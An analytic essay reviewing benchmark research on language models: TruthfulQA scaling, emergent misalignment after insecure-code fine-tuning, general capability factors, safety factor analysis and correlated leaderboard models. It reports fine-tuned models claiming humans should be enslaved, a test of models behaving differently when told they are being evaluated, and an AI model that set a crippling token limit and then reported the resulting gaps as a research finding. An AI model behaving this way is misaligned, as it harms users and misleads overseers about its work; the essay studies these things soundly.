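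Both models answer the same questions, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise. If their right and wrong answers correlate at 0.5, the interval shrinks to about ±0.23, which still covers both phases. Rerunning the test would give nearly identical scores, but the uncertainty matters for a claim about truthfulness in general, because a different set of 817 questions would have given different scores. The interval also leaves out random variation between training runs, which could be considerable.

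Smaller steps are worse. If HellaSwag rises by only 3 points between neighbouring sizes, the same error in TruthfulQA gives an interval of ±1.5.

Noise can also make scores fall and then rise with model size. If three models are equally truthful and their measured scores differ only by chance, the middle-sized one will have the lowest score a third of the time. Neighbouring couplings share a model, so if that model's score is low by chance, the first coupling will be too low and the next too high. A family of three models, such as Falcon, is therefore weak evidence of a transition.

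Amin does use a within-family correlation as a check. Among models in the positive phase, subtracting each family's average raises the correlation between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores from 0.71 to 0.82. But Amin puts models in this phase because their TruthfulQA scores rose along with their HellaSwag scores between neighbouring sizes, so a positive correlation within families largely follows from how the models were selected.

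The evidence supports only a rough pattern, in which TruthfulQA scores fell with size in several families of small models and rose in some families and panels that included larger models. I would not rely on any of the individual critical sizes.

### Does curated data remove the negative phase?

Amin attributes much of the difference between families to training data. Phi's developer used curated and synthetic text, and Amin classifies Gemma as a curated-data family too. They are the only two curated-data families among the 16, and also the only two without a negative phase. The probability of this match arising by chance is 1 in 120, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation, provided that Amin chose the labels without looking at the results.

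The larger problem is that Phi and Gemma differ from the other families in more than their data. Amin attributes Gemma 4's results to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and to a new architecture. Phi is then the main example of data curation alone, but its developer and training recipe also differ from those of every other family. OPT is also a problem, because Amin counts it as a standard family but puts its critical size at its smallest model, which is hardly different from having no negative phase.

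Gopher gives the data explanation some support, though this too is a comparison between developers. Its developer filtered the training text heavily for quality, and *Scaling Language Models* suggests that a representative dataset allowed larger models to do better.

A comparison within one developer's models would be more convincing. Amin compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters with Qwen3 at 1.7 billion, and reports that coupling, which measures how similarly a model represents reasoning and truthfulness internally, rose from 0.025 to 0.830. Coupling does not measure changes in benchmark scores. Amin acknowledges that other parts of the recipe changed between the generations, so the comparison is not controlled, but elsewhere the paper attributes the change to "training curation alone".

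Amin's evidence about architecture also has a statistical problem. Dividing both benchmark scores by the model's width (the number of values in its internal representation) turns the negative correlations positive in all five families tested. Suppose a model ten times as wide as another scores 60 instead of 30 on HellaSwag, and 20 instead of 25 on TruthfulQA. Dividing by relative width reduces the wider model's scores to 6 and 2, so both scores now fall as width increases. Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious correlation, and gives separate evidence from inside the models.

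To test the data explanation properly, a developer could train the same four or five model sizes twice, once on ordinary web text and once on curated text, with everything else unchanged. A difference between the two trends would then be due to the data.

### Emergent misalignment in 13 models

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to this kind of experiment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes how fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause disturbing behavior unrelated to code, such as claims that humans should be enslaved.

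Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means the insecure code lowered alignment scores more than the secure code did.

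The secure copies are important because fine-tuning on harmless material can also damage alignment. Models that started out more aligned lost more alignment during insecure fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. But initial alignment hardly predicted the difference between the insecure and secure copies (−0.15). Without the secure copies, readers could easily have concluded that well-aligned models are especially vulnerable to insecure code.

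The table shows the effects, averaged over two training runs where both are available.

| Family | Extra harm from insecure code |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B 0.00, 30B 0.27, 30B base 0.67, 235B 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8B 0.20, 8B base 0.07, 70B −0.02, 70B base 1.53 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B −0.97, 120B 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B 3.74, 671B base 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimated) 2.38 |

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect (p = 0.012), which they attribute to models above 200 billion parameters. Recalculating it from these averages, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.75. Without the four models of 200 billion parameters or more, the recalculated correlation falls to 0.34, with a 95% interval from about −0.42 to +0.82, so the smaller models alone provide very little evidence about whether size matters.

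They also discuss a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. It found a correlation of −0.63, which Schreiber and Goldstein interpret as less misalignment in larger models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They consider this compatible with a threshold above 200 billion parameters, below which the effect is always small. They may be right, but the correlation in the 2025 study is nearly as strong as theirs and in the opposite direction. Someone who tested only the smaller models could have concluded that increasing model size reduces emergent misalignment.

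The comparison within families is more favorable to their conclusion. After subtracting each family's averages, the correlation is still 0.56, though with so few models it isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). Within families, a tenfold increase in size goes with 0.7 points of extra harm, just over half the 1.3 points in the pooled data.

The values for the three Qwen3 chat models rise steadily from 0.00 to 1.12. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. About 42% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were misaligned, compared with 0 to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Comparing Qwen3 models with each other gives better evidence about size than comparing Llama with DeepSeek, but models in the same family can still differ in their training. The large effect at 32 billion parameters also counts against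 200 billion as a general threshold.

### An experimental effect and an observational trend

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the effect of insecure code experimentally in each of the 13 models. They started with two identical copies of each model and chose what code each copy learned from, so a difference larger than the noise between runs must come from the code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the differences were 3.06 and 4.42 in the two runs, both highly significant.

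The relation between this effect and model size is observational, because Schreiber and Goldstein did not vary size while holding the models' other properties fixed. The largest models also have particular developers, training data and post-training, any of which could make them respond more strongly to insecure code. Subtracting the secure copy's score removes any difference in alignment that both copies share, but not differences in how strongly the models react to insecure code.

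The effect varied widely between models of the same size, so factors other than size can matter a lot. The two DeepSeek models both have 671 billion parameters, but the effect was 3.74 in one and 1.82 in the other. At 70 billion parameters, it was 1.53 in the Llama base model and about zero in the newer instruction-tuned model. The two DeepSeek models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence about the largest sizes than two unrelated models would.

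Fine-tuning also varied across models, because Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, by a rule intended to suit that model. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the extra misalignment while preserving nearly all of the skill at writing insecure code. If the rule was relatively more aggressive for large models, it could have produced part of the trend with size.

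The trend may also depend on when training stops. After 8 of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task in both runs and showed no statistically significant emergent misalignment. A correlation computed at that point would probably have been much weaker, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect at the end of training.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This shows that the trend isn't specific to code, but it is much weaker evidence that size is the cause. They used the same 12 open-weight models as before, so anything else that distinguishes the large models could still explain the trend. They acknowledge that the trend may reflect model family and that the sample is too small for definitive causal claims.

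Other moderators are easier to vary than model size. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the format of the training data substantially changes how strong the effect is. A researcher can fine-tune copies of one model on the same material in two formats, and so control both the harmful content and its format. To do the same for size, someone would have to train a whole family of models from scratch, changing only size, as Pythia's developers tried to do, and then fine-tune every model on secure and insecure code. This would be very expensive, because insecure code had its clearest effects in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and Pythia stops at 12 billion.

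## The general capability factor and the models it comes from

A single capability score can summarise many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. *Safetywashing* found that one component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in scores on twelve tests. Researchers often call such a component a general capability factor. It might exist because one ability underlies all the tests, or because developers with the resources to improve one skill usually improve the rest too. Only the first explanation gives an engineer much reason to expect that adding mathematics problems to the training data will also improve a model's programming.

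### Claude models and the second component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI looks for such components in the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with results at several reasoning settings, it used the best result. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, then ran a principal component analysis.

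The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Epoch AI judged the other components by comparing their sizes with those of components from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component gives positive weight to tests of agents that operate a computer, and negative weight to two vision tests and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The analyst first took a high score to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague immediately said "it's Claude". The five models at one end are all Claude models, and the five at the other are all OpenAI's.

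The clearest component left after removing general capability separates two developers' models. If the panel had contained no Claude models, this component might well have been indistinguishable from noise. The ten models also provide less evidence for it than their number suggests, because one end includes two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other includes two versions of GPT-4o as well as GPT-4o mini.

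The filters may have made the first component larger. A model gets eight or more scores when people want to know how good it is at many things, so the panel probably leaves out most specialised models, and including them would weaken the correlations between skills. Filling in missing scores from similar models can strengthen both components, since the most similar models often belong to the same family. The comparison with random data was also too lenient unless that data had the same gaps, filled in the same way.

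### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers work on many skills because customers want models that have them.

An invented example shows why test scores can't distinguish the two. Four developers each train one model.

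| Model | Maths score | Programming score | Contingent world: spending on maths / programming | Deep world: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 / 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 60 / 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 / 80 | 80 |

In the contingent world, each score equals the money spent on that skill. In the deep world, every unit of spending raises general ability by half a point, whichever skill it was meant for, and models 2 and 3 score 10 points above or below their ability by luck. The scores are identical in both worlds. They correlate at 0.8, so the first component explains (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of their variance.

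Now suppose the first developer spends 20 more on maths. In the contingent world, its maths score rises from 20 to 40 and its programming score stays at 20. In the deep world, both scores rise to 30.

The same holds for any number of tests. If each score is the sum of a part that all tests share and an independent part of its own, the correlation between any two tests is

r = V_shared / (V_shared + V_own)

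where V is the variance of each part across models. The shared part can be an ability or a budget. In the second case the budget is a confounder, and the factor describes how rich or how recent the developers' projects were.

Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, in which it had not invested similarly. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if the skills transferred well. There is also evidence for the deep world. Early language models trained on fairly uncurated web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks, and researchers who gave every model in a panel the same fine-tuning still found nearly a single factor.

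The truth is probably somewhere in between. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. That would be a good test, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. A developer could test this more directly by training a copy of a model on one skill and measuring its other skills.

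### Six years of models or one

The factor can also look more or less dominant depending on how far apart the models are. In a separate study, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It included only the 15 or 17 benchmarks (the write-up gives both numbers) that shared at least five models with each of the others. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although one passage in the write-up swaps these figures.

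With only five models, two unrelated rankings correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance can't explain a median of 0.73 over about a hundred pairs, but many of the individual correlations must be imprecise.

The range of models is a bigger problem for interpreting the 0.73. METR's Time Horizons benchmark, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the first below the second. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that another benchmark could easily order some of them differently. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will tend to correlate more with one another for this reason. It doesn't report separate medians for wide and narrow ranges, so the size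 of the effect in its data is unknown.

A rough calculation shows that it could be large. For K standardised tests with an average correlation of r̄, the first component accounts for at least

(1 + (K − 1) r̄) / K

of the variance, and for exactly that much if all the correlations are equal. For the twelve tests in *Safetywashing*, whose average correlation is 0.675, this gives 70.2%, just under the actual 70.8%. Fifteen tests that all correlate at 0.73 would have a first component with 75% of the variance. Suppose a researcher then keeps only recent models, and this halves the spread in whatever the tests share but leaves the independent part of each test alone. The correlations fall to 0.40 and the component shrinks to 44%.

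If Epoch AI's component analysis used standardised scores, then by this formula the average correlation was at most about 0.5, because the first component had half the variance. This is well below the median correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's other analysis. The two analyses used different benchmarks and models and handled missing scores differently, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

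### One factor or three?

Other researchers have found a different number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models, all long obsolete, on 27 tasks. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of unobserved quantities that could produce the correlations between tests. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning, and concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

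*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports one general factor instead, along with a narrower factor that combines domain knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters scored higher on both, with diminishing returns.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Burnell and colleagues' panel, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so a first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. Epoch AI described its data as dominated by a single dimension on the basis of a smaller share. The three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. An analyst who expected a general factor because of research on human intelligence, as in the other paper, could have described much the same correlations as one general factor with narrower ones beneath it.

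The three factors also depend heavily on one group of models. OpenAI trained nine of the 29 models, and five of those are from its InstructGPT family, which it had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the reasoning factor, the two largest InstructGPT models score 3.58 and 3.11, and the next-highest model scores 1.04. By calculation from the published scores, those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning factor. The smallest InstructGPT model, which scores −4.00 on the language modelling factor, accounts for 56% of the variance in that factor.

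Surprisingly, TruthfulQA and the bias test BBQ are among the tasks most closely tied to the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model must reason in the moment to avoid a misconception or a stereotype. They may be right, but the two tests would also be tied to this factor if OpenAI's fine-tuning had separately improved truthfulness, bias and mathematics in the same two models. A second, Bayesian factor analysis gave similar factors, but it used the same 29 models and so can't rule out this explanation.

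Across the panel, instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and +0.44 with reasoning. Burnell and colleagues infer that a change that improves one of a model's abilities might impair another. The panel contains several pairs of same-size models from the same developer, one instruction-tuned and one not, so one can look for the trade-off more directly by comparing the models in each pair.

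| Without → with instruction tuning | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada → InstructGPT ada | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
| GPT-3 babbage → InstructGPT babbage | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
| GPT-3 curie → InstructGPT curie | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |
| GPT-3 davinci → InstructGPT davinci-003 | 0.13 → 0.47 | −0.02 → 3.58 |
| Cohere medium → Command, 6 billion | −0.30 → −0.61 | −0.55 → −0.43 |
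| Cohere xlarge → Command, 52 billion | −0.02 → −0.46 | −0.01 → 0.50 |

In OpenAI's three smaller pairs, language modelling got much worse and reasoning hardly moved. In the largest pair, both improved. OpenAI's models contribute heavily to both correlations, yet none of the four pairs shows a clear trade-off, because the losses in language modelling and the gain in reasoning occur in different pairs. Cohere's two pairs show a mild trade-off. The models in a pair may differ in more than instruction tuning, so this comparison isn't a clean experiment either, but it is closer to what a developer would want to know than the two correlations across the panel.

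### Three safety factors in 134 models

The largest analysis of this kind for safety is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models but ran the factor analysis only on the 134 with a valid score on every question, whereas Epoch AI had filled in missing scores.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. The chance that model m gives the safe answer to question j is

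P = σ(a_j (θ_m − b_j))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and θ_m is the model's ability. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply the question separates models above that point from models below it. The team estimated a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks and then factor-analysed the eight abilities.

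*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* names its three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The single-factor figure is close to the "about half" in Epoch AI's analysis, although the methods differ slightly and the numbers of tests differ, yet here the team concludes that a single ability can't summarise the benchmarks. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the remaining variance in Epoch AI's data looked mostly like noise, while here a second factor explains another 22 percentage points.

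Some of the safety benchmarks also conflict with each other. Refusing more requests raises a model's score on HarmBench and lowers it on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks is only 0.10. TruthfulQA and a benchmark that disguises harmful requests in literary styles both reward apparently good behavior, but their correlation is −0.56.

The three-factor result is less certain than the abstract implies. One standard criterion selects two factors and another selects three. When the team analysed the individual questions instead of the eight benchmark abilities, one criterion again favored two factors, and predictions for held-out models kept improving slightly even with a fourth. The team treats "at least two" as the robust finding.

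The factor names also call for some caution. The truthfulness factor is based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, but Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and a health benchmark, which correlate at 0.58 and are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching. Models that word their refusals in the expected way would do well on both, so part of this factor may reflect the scoring method. The team does say that the names only summarise which benchmarks group together.

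Refusal strictness is better supported, since several benchmarks with different scoring methods give similar results. It would also be expected if each developer chose a level of caution and trained all its models to it. Five developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai) account for 100 of the 192 models. An analyst could subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and repeat the factor analysis. If the factor disappeared, it would mainly describe differences in company policy.

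### From differences between models to abilities inside one

A factor summarizes how scores differ across models, which doesn't by itself show that each model contains some amount of reasoning or refusal strictness that produces its scores. Psychologists debated the same issue about human intelligence. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people doesn't by itself describe anything in one person's mind. Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that the structure of differences between people matches the structure of changes within a person only under strict conditions. Roughly, everyone must follow the same process, and it must be stable over time.

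Expensive cars, for example, tend to have stronger engines, better brakes and quieter cabins, so a factor analysis of many cars would produce a general quality factor. That factor would be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't correspond to a component in any car, and fitting a stronger engine doesn't make the cabin quieter.

Conversely, a mechanism that every model has in equal measure can't appear as a factor, even if every answer depends on it, because it produces no differences between models. The safety study reasonably removed questions on which all models gave the same result, because they don't help distinguish models. The abilities it reports therefore describe how the models in this panel differ.

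The same study contains a rare test of the effect of changing a single model. The team gave models a system prompt saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then reran part of HarmBench. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, and in others only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The team then measured how improbable each pattern of answers was, given the model's estimated ability. For example, it is improbable that a model would pass hard questions but fail easy ones. They set the threshold for improbability so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models.

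When the instruction applied to every question, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is about 1. The threshold flagged only 35% of these runs, so a model told to be cautious about everything often looked like an ordinary stricter model. When the instruction covered only the weakest kind of harm, the threshold flagged 90% of the runs. The cross-model factor therefore described some changes to a model fairly well and others badly. These were prompt changes, and training might have different effects, but a developer who adds refusal data for one kind of harm shouldn't assume the whole refusal factor will move.

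### Index scores and real work

Even when choosing between finished models, a single index can hide differences in specific skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads Astra 167 to 164. Astra's two-point lead on the overall index is also small compared with revisions to the index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166.

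Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. In the October round, six models were given 11 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of their work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

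The tie is imprecise because there were only 11 tasks. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so one model could still be 10 points better than the other. The averages also leave out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

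The November round included the successors of both models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for employees.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also uneven across tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it ranked first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from chip design to law, despite being weak at software engineering.

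Such unevenness is compatible with a strong general factor. In Epoch AI's correlation study, the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, though this figure is inflated because the index includes each benchmark. If we treat it as an ordinary Pearson correlation, the benchmark scores of models with the same index value have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.44 times the benchmark's overall standard deviation. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.62 times the overall one. If a benchmark's overall standard deviation is 20 points, two models with the same index value would often differ by 12 points or more.

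## Leaderboards full of related models

Many of the panels so far were too small to estimate a correlation precisely. Public leaderboards include far more models, but this may not solve the problem, because many of the models are related. One snapshot of the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Most are fine-tunes of a few base models, or merges, which combine the parameters of several models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) counts 796 versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in the snapshot, including 332 of its 14-billion-parameter model.

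Biologists have the same problem with species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species aren't independent data points, because they inherit traits from common ancestors. He imagined 40 species descended from two ancestors, 20 from each. If the two ancestors happen to differ in two traits, the 40 species form two clusters on a chart, and a line through them looks like strong evidence that the traits go together, even though the data contain little more than one comparison. Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree instead of the species, much as a within-family comparison uses the differences between sibling models.

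### How many independent models is a leaderboard worth?

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how much information a sample loses when its members come in similar groups. If n models fall into equal groups of m, and the scores of models in the same group correlate at ρ, then the effective sample size for estimating an average is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, every model counts as independent, and when ρ is 1, each group counts as one model. Forty models from 12 developers form groups of 3.33 on average. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 40 / (1 + 2.33 × 0.5), or about 18 independent models.

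The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks had a panel of this size. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third to a half of the variation in its safety rankings, so 0.5 is a reasonable value to try. The audit's groups were unequal, which reduces the effective sample size further because m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. With eight models from OpenAI and one from some other developers, m is about 4.5 and the effective sample size falls to about 14.

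On a leaderboard, a thousand fine-tunes of five base models, again with ρ = 0.5, count as about 10 independent models. Adding another thousand fine-tunes of the same five would barely raise the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of base models divided by ρ, or 10 in this case.

Kish's formula applies to averages and to comparisons between families, but a slope within families behaves differently. Compared with unrelated models that have the same spread in capability, related models multiply the variance of an estimated slope by

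1 + (m − 1)ρ_x ρ

Here ρ_x is the correlation of capability within families, and ρ is the within-family correlation of the part of safety that capability doesn't explain. If all models in a family are equally capable, ρ_x is 1 and the factor is the same as Kish's. If the analyst first subtracts each family's average capability, the deviations in each family add up to zero, so ρ_x is −1/(m − 1) and the factor becomes 1 − ρ.

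With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the within-family slope is therefore half what it would be with unrelated models. Comparing models within a family cancels out whatever makes the whole family safer, so using related models helps here. But models in the same family often cover a narrow range of capability, and a family with only one model adds nothing to the estimate. The formula also assumes that every family has the same slope. If slopes differ, the number of families again limits how well we can estimate the average slope.

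### Shared mistakes and hidden relatives

Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

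In a regression on pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On HELM, which includes many closed models of unknown architecture, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Strong models from rival developers therefore aren't fully independent either. This may be because they miss only the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may seem especially plausible.

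The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model is in 348 of them, so the pairs are not independent. The regression's standard errors, most of them around 0.001, are too small if it treats them as independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses 38 models, which form 703 pairs, and computes its intervals by resampling models instead of pairs.

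These agreement rates can't be used directly in Kish's formula, which needs the correlation of overall scores, because two models can have the same score and miss different questions. But the rates do show that a developer's name is an incomplete guide to which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

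An analyst can also look for relatives in the models' outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from population genetics, with the opening of a text in the role of a gene and its possible continuations as the variants of that gene. They have each model continue 128 openings 32 times and record the first four characters. If p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies with which two models give each continuation, their similarity is

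S = Σ p₁p₂ / √(Σ p₁² × Σ p₂²)

summed over all openings and continuations. Suppose that there is only one opening, and that one model continues it with "ther" 75% of the time and "then" 25% of the time, while the other does the reverse. Then S = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. Identical frequencies would give 1, and no continuations in common would give 0.

Yax and colleagues use these similarities to build family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. For five recent models in the Mistral family, the tree has the same branches as the documented history. The similarities also predict benchmark scores. They tested this by leaving out one whole family at a time, because the regression would look more accurate than it should on one Llama model if it had been fitted to other Llama models.

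Similar outputs don't prove that two models are related by descent. Their developers may have trained on much the same text, or one may have trained on the other's outputs. The cause hardly matters for counting independent models, because any of the three would make the models alike. But outputs reveal only part of what makes models fail together. Tieman and Markou compress two models' responses together to measure how much structure they share. Pairs that shared less structure gave fewer identical wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, but the average correlation was only −0.22 after adjustment for capability and similarity of meaning.

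### Comparing only fine-tunes of the same base model

Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a confounder. A strong base model tends to raise its fine-tunes' scores on every benchmark, so two benchmarks can correlate across the leaderboard even if fine-tuning that improves one never improves the other. They identified the base model behind each of 3,360 entries and analysed the fine-tunes of each common base model separately.

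Three principal components account for 97% of the variance in the six benchmarks across the whole leaderboard. For five of the eight most common base models, the three components capture almost the same combinations of benchmarks, with pairwise distances of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, are 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five. Analyzing the whole leaderboard together obscures these differences.

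A leaderboard full of related models can also suggest false relationships. When Jin and colleagues grouped the entries by number of parameters and amount of training data, small models trained on a lot of data seemed to have an unusual pattern of skills. But the other groups, which had looked alike, turned out to be mixtures of base models with very different patterns. The researchers concluded that the apparent effect of size and data was a coincidence.

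Separating models by base model also improves predictions of their scores. In 20 tests, Jin and colleagues hid three benchmark scores for half of the Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes and then estimated them. In 19 of the tests, estimates based only on the other Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes had a lower average error than estimates based on the entire leaderboard. The 332 closely related models are therefore useful for predicting one another's scores, even though we can learn little about the market from them.

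### From instruction following to mathematics

Jin and colleagues go further and claim to find which capabilities cause others. Their model has two parts. A model's six benchmark scores x are a linear function of three hidden capabilities z, and the capabilities form a hierarchy:

x = Gz

z₁ = s₁ε₁

z₂ = a z₁ + s₂ε₂

z₃ = b z₁ + c z₂ + s₃ε₃

The matrix G is the same for every base model, while the other coefficients can differ. Each ε represents an independent influence, such as a kind of fine-tuning, that directly affects one capability. A change in ε₂ therefore changes z₂ and, through it, z₃, but does not affect z₁.

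Correlations among the fine-tunes of one base model can't reveal this order, so the method compares several base models. For each, independent component analysis finds combinations of scores that vary independently. If all the base models share the hierarchy, the combination for z₁ must be the same in each, apart from its scale. The second must be a mixture of the first and one new combination, and so on. The algorithm tries every order and keeps the one that fits best.

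The best fit came from four base models, two from Meta (Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). Jin and colleagues interpret z₁ as general problem-solving, because it mainly reflects the broad reasoning tests BBH and MMLU-Pro. They interpret z₂ as instruction following, which the benchmark IFEval measures, and z₃ as mathematics. The coefficient c, from instruction following to mathematics, is 0.27 and 0.31 for the two Llama models and 0.59 and 0.54 for the two Qwen models. Taken literally, these coefficients imply that raising the instruction-following factor by 10 points through fine-tuning would raise the maths score by about 3 points in Llama and 5 or 6 in Qwen.

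This causal reading needs strong assumptions. Holding the base model fixed removes differences in pretraining, but not differences between the people who fine-tune it. A skilled team with good data may improve both instruction following and mathematics, which would violate the assumption of independent influences. Jin and colleagues make a related point about their estimates of the average effect of fine-tuning. If people who care about mathematics prefer to start from Qwen, a comparison of Qwen and Llama fine-tunes mixes the effect of the base model with the effect of the training people chose for it.

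The instruction-following factor also partly measures maths. It weights IFEval at 0.93 and the maths benchmark at 0.77, while the mathematics factor is almost exactly the maths score. A sum with these weights would correlate with the maths score at 0.64 even if the two benchmarks were unrelated and had equal spreads.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured their scores before and after.

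| Base model | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

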